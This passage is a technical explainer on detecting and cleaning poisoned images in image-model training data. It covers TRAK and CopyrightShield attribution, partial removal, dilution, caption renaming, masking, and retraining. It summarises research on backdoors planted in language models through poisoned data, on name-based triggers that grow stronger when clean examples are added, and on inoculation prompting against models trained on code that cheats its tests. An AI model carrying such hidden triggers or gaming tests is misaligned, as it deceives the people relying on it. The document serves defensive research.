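For each training image $x_i$, a program computes the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one number per weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Two images with similar gradients push the model in similar directions during training. The lists are far too long to store, since 3,000 gradients for the 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would fill about 10 terabytes. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, $P$, which shortens it but roughly preserves the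 similarities between gradients:

$$\phi_i=P^\top\nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

With 10,000 numbers per image, the 3,000 lists take up only about 120 megabytes. The program does the same for the unwanted output, which gives $\phi_0$, and computes a score for each training image:

$$\tau_i=\phi_0^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$$

Here $\Phi$ is a table whose rows are the shortened gradients of all the training images. The inverse in the middle reduces the weight of directions that many images share. For example, if every tarot card pushes the model towards heavy outlines, that push shows little about which card mattered most. The full TRAK formula also multiplies each score by the size of the model's remaining error on that image, but Guo and colleagues leave this factor out.

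TRAK would probably work less well for a trigger-free logo, for two reasons. First, the gradient for a picture of a backpack on a hill reflects the hill and sky as well as the small logo, so the highest scores may go to other pictures of backpacks and hills. Second, if a quarter of the set carries the logo, the part of the gradient that teaches the logo is itself a common direction, which the inverse downweights. Both points are inferences from the formula, since no one appears to have tested TRAK on Silent Branding.

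### What CopyrightShield achieved

CopyrightShield adapts TRAK to SilentBadDiffusion by focusing on the copied elements. It finds the area of each image that matches a phrase from the suspicious prompt and masks everything else. It then replaces the loss in the gradient with the SSCD similarity between the masked training image and the masked output. It classifies an image as poisoned if the image's score for any phrase is above a threshold.

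Guo and colleagues tested this on Pokémon pictures and on a mixture of ordinary web images from COYO with poisoned images aimed at copying Midjourney pictures. They used 20 target pictures for each. To summarize the results, they give the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, another name for the detection rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

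The average F1 over both datasets and three poisoning ratios was 0.665. For COYO and Midjourney at a poisoning ratio of 10%, F1 was 0.691, with a precision of 0.883 and a recall of 0.567. Plain TRAK did worse in the same setting, with a precision of 0.529 and a recall of 0.428.

The table applies the COYO and Midjourney results to a set of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned.

| Score threshold | Images removed | Clean images among them | Poisoned images left | Remaining ratio |
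|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 101 | 38 | 36 | 4.0% |
| 0.35 | 64 | 8 | 43 | 4.6% |
| 0.40 | 54 | 5 | 52 | 5.4% |

Guo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.35 because it gave the highest F1. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which doesn't suit someone cleaning a dataset. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 removes about seven more poisoned images, along with 30 more clean ones. That is worthwhile when the dataset starts with 900 clean images, but more than a third of the poisoned images still remain.

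CopyrightShield also needs a known bad output and the prompt that produced it, so it can't discover an attack. The method relies on a copied element being in about the same place in the training image and the output. That is reasonable for an attack that reproduces one fixed picture, but Silent Branding puts its logo on a collar in one image and a shop sign in another. CopyrightShield's masks also depend on phrases in the captions, and Silent Branding's captions don't mention the logo. A user could replace the phrase with the word "logo" and let the mask's position vary, but that would be a new, untested method. Guo and colleagues tested CopyrightShield only against SilentBadDiffusion, on early versions of Stable Diffusion.

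### Is 4.6% low enough?

At a threshold of 0.35, 43 poisoned images remain among 936. If they carry a trigger-free logo and are spread evenly over the set, the model should draw the logo in roughly 2% of its pictures, about half their share of the data, although this extrapolates well below the ratios tested. A hobbyist might accept that rate, but a company that generates thousands of pictures for customers probably wouldn't.

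The calculation is much less favourable if the attacker tied the logo to one subject. Suppose that all 100 poisoned images show backpacks, and that the set has 50 clean backpack images as well. Before cleaning, 67% of the backpacks have the logo. Afterwards, 43 of about 93 do, which is still 46%. Write $r$ for the original poisoning ratio, $g$ for the share of the set that shows the subject and $d$ for the recall. If the search removes few clean images, the ratio within the subject becomes

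$$p_{\text{group}}=\frac{(1-d)\,r}{g-d\,r}$$

To get below 5% here, the search can miss at most two of the 100 poisoned images, so it needs a recall of at least 98%. If someone notices that the logo appears only on backpacks, it is easier to delete all 150 backpack images. This also removes 50 good images, but the original model can already draw backpacks.

### What partial cleaning does to a model

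Wang and colleagues tested partial removal by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000 clean images plus all, half, 30% or 5% of their poisoned images. In another experiment, they kept all the poisoned images, 118 on average, and varied the number of clean ones. The table below shows both sets of results, sorted by poisoning ratio.

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Ratio | Outputs that copy the target |
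|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Whether the team removed poisoned images or added clean ones, the copying rate followed the ratio closely. The last row suggests that a search can miss a few poisoned images without harm. But SilentBadDiffusion needs the model to learn roughly five elements and combine them, and six images provide hardly more than one example of each. A model could well learn a single logo from fewer than six.

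The results in CopyrightShield are less encouraging. When Guo and colleagues used only its detection step, the copying rate for COYO and Midjourney fell from 51.9% to 40.3% at a poisoning ratio of 10%. This is about what we would expect from the remaining ratio of 4.6%, since an undefended set with 5% poisoned images had a rate of 46.5%. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, going from 10% to 5% reduced the copying of Midjourney pictures from 47.61% to 17.14%. Halving the ratio thus cut the copying rate by about a tenth in one study and almost two thirds in the other. The clean images came from different collections, but that seems a weak explanation for so large a gap. Removing about half of the poisoned images therefore doesn't necessarily remove half of the effect.

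A larger experiment concerned unsafe images, such as nudity and violence, rather than a planted attack. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model from scratch on datasets with different shares of these images. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

| Unsafe images in training | Dataset size | Unsafe pictures generated |
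|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

The 1.2% row for 7.9 million images and the 9.6% row for 1 million contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. The smaller dataset produced the less safe model, so the proportion mattered more than the number. Training for twice as long at a fixed proportion of 0.6% barely changed the result. Lowering the proportion also helped less at the high end. Cutting it from 9.6% to 5%, a clean-up about as thorough as CopyrightShield's, improved safety by less than one percentage point.

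Even with no known unsafe images in training, 16.6% of the pictures the model generated were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that their filter had missed some, so they removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless parts into unsafe pictures. Removing every poisoned image should work better against an invented emblem, because the model would never have seen it. A famous logo would still appear as often as the original model already draws it.

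In the study, about 1% of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts were unsafe, regardless of the training data. A trigger-free logo, by contrast, is designed to appear under ordinary prompts, so the curve may have a different shape for logos.

### When adding clean images makes things worse

The results for image generators suggest a simple remedy: diluting the poisoned images with clean ones. In other kinds of model, dilution can make the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network barely learned to associate the patch with 7. When the test pictures showed other digits with the patch, it classified only 9.8% of them as 7. After the team added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to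 4 to the training data, that share rose to 60.5%.

The same thing happened in language models. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, a copy trained on it answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

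The explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show what the behaviour belongs to. It could go with the name or with the task of listing numbers. Clean lists without the name rule out the task, so the model attaches the behaviour to the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. In slightly different symbols, the strength of the planted behaviour is

$$S=\frac{1}{1+b/n_p+b/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

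where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ represent how strongly training resists changing what the model does with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values, $a=50$ and $b=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Removing half of the poisoned examples from that mixture lowers it only to 0.62, and removing 90% lowers it to 0.25.

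Clarke and colleagues didn't test image generators, and in the table of SilentBadDiffusion results, clean images weakened the attack. The two findings may be compatible, because the clean images in the SilentBadDiffusion tests came from general web collections and didn't closely match the poisoned ones. The effect Clarke and colleagues found also needs a trigger that the clean examples lack. When they removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Adding clean images should therefore just dilute a logo that is spread evenly through the data and has no trigger.

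If a logo is tied to backpacks, it probably matters which clean images are added. Adding 5,000 street scenes leaves the logo on 46% of the backpacks in the training data, and might even help the model learn that the logo belongs on backpacks. Adding 500 clean pictures of backpacks lowers that share to about 7%. This prediction is based on the proportion of backpack images that carry the logo, but no one seems to have tried adding clean backpack images as a remedy.

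### Naming the pattern in the captions

If the images are too valuable to delete, curators can add an invented name for the logo to their captions. A model trained on captions such as "a backpack with a zorvex emblem" can learn to link the emblem to "zorvex" and leave the emblem out when the prompt doesn't include that word.

Jang and colleagues used such captions for a different purpose. They put a special name for a logo in the training captions to teach an image model to draw it on request, which their program needed before it could add the logo to other people's pictures. This shows that a model can learn to draw a logo when the prompt includes its name, but not that the model will leave the logo out when the name is missing.

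The closest evidence for the second part comes from language models. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed training prompts to explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, a method they call inoculation prompting. For example, if the training data contained code that cheats on its tests, the prompt would tell the model to hard-code the answers. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the desired abilities.

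Clarke and colleagues found that, as a side effect of training, an inoculation prompt became a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained a model on examples of cheating that came with the inoculation prompt, mixed with clean examples that had an ordinary one. Under the ordinary prompt, 4.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, about the same as before training. The rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 9.5% under a similar prompt that was not used in training.

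By analogy, a model trained on renamed captions could probably still draw the logo, and might draw it when a prompt contains related words. An invented name is therefore safer than "logo" or "badge", which users will type. Renaming doesn't help with poisoned images that the search missed, because their captions still don't mention the logo. Renaming is most useful for small sets. If 39 of 78 tarot cards carry an emblem and no clean scan exists, deleting them would remove half the deck.

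### Erasing or masking the logo

The search gives the position of each logo, so another option is to remove only that part of the picture. If an original exists, the best repair is to copy the area back from it. Otherwise an image-editing model can paint over the logo, though no published test appears to cover this. The editor could leave a similar smooth patch in 150 pictures, which would itself be a recurring pattern that no caption mentions. Running the region search again on the repaired images, with a few of the patches as references, would show whether this has happened.

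It is also possible to leave the pictures alone and exclude the logo from the loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|m\odot(\hat{\epsilon}-\epsilon)\|^2$$

The mask $m$ is 0 over the logo and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Training then doesn't reward the model for predicting the logo correctly. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the latent covers 8 by 8 pixels and contains some information from neighbouring cells, so the mask should extend a little beyond the logo. Styborski and colleagues used a similar mask against faint perturbations, with good results, but its effect on logos is only inferred.

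### Retraining, or giving up the dataset

Cleaning the images doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The fix for a LoRA is to delete the add-on file and train a new one, while a fully fine-tuned model has to be restored to its original weights.

Evidence from Friedrich and colleagues weighs against saving time by continuing to train the poisoned model on the cleaned set. They fine-tuned their models on a small set of images that all four classifiers judged entirely safe. The model whose earlier training data was 9.6% unsafe started 9.8 percentage points worse than the cleanest one and was still 6.9 points worse afterwards. The safe images also made every model less safe, perhaps because they made it better at drawing realistic pictures in general. An invented logo probably wouldn't appear more often for that reason, but it may well persist through the extra training, as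 the gap between the models did.

CopyrightShield combines removal with modified retraining. It adds a penalty to the loss that discourages the model from learning the link between the detected images' captions and their contents, and weights the penalty by the images' attribution scores. For COYO and Midjourney at a ratio of 10%, this lowered the copying rate from 51.9% to 21.7%, compared with 40.3% for detection alone. Quality scores hardly changed, but the model still copied a protected picture in about one in five attempts.

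After retraining, the person can generate pictures from the prompts that first showed the logo and use the detector to count how many contain it. If the logo still appears, the search most likely missed some images, and it makes sense to search again with a looser threshold.

Discarding the dataset is the only remedy that doesn't depend on finding every poisoned image. Users lose little if a clean original is available, as with the Midjourney and tarot sets that Jang and colleagues altered. Discarding is also the sensible choice when the pattern looks deliberate and the uploader can't explain it, because someone who planted one pattern may have planted others. Clarke and colleagues planted five behaviours at once in a single language model, each tied to a different name. A search that uses one logo as its reference would miss any other patterns.

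The commit ID, the file hashes and a few of the clearest crops are worth saving before anything is deleted. Other people may have trained on the same files, and they can use these records to check their own copies and search for the same logo.
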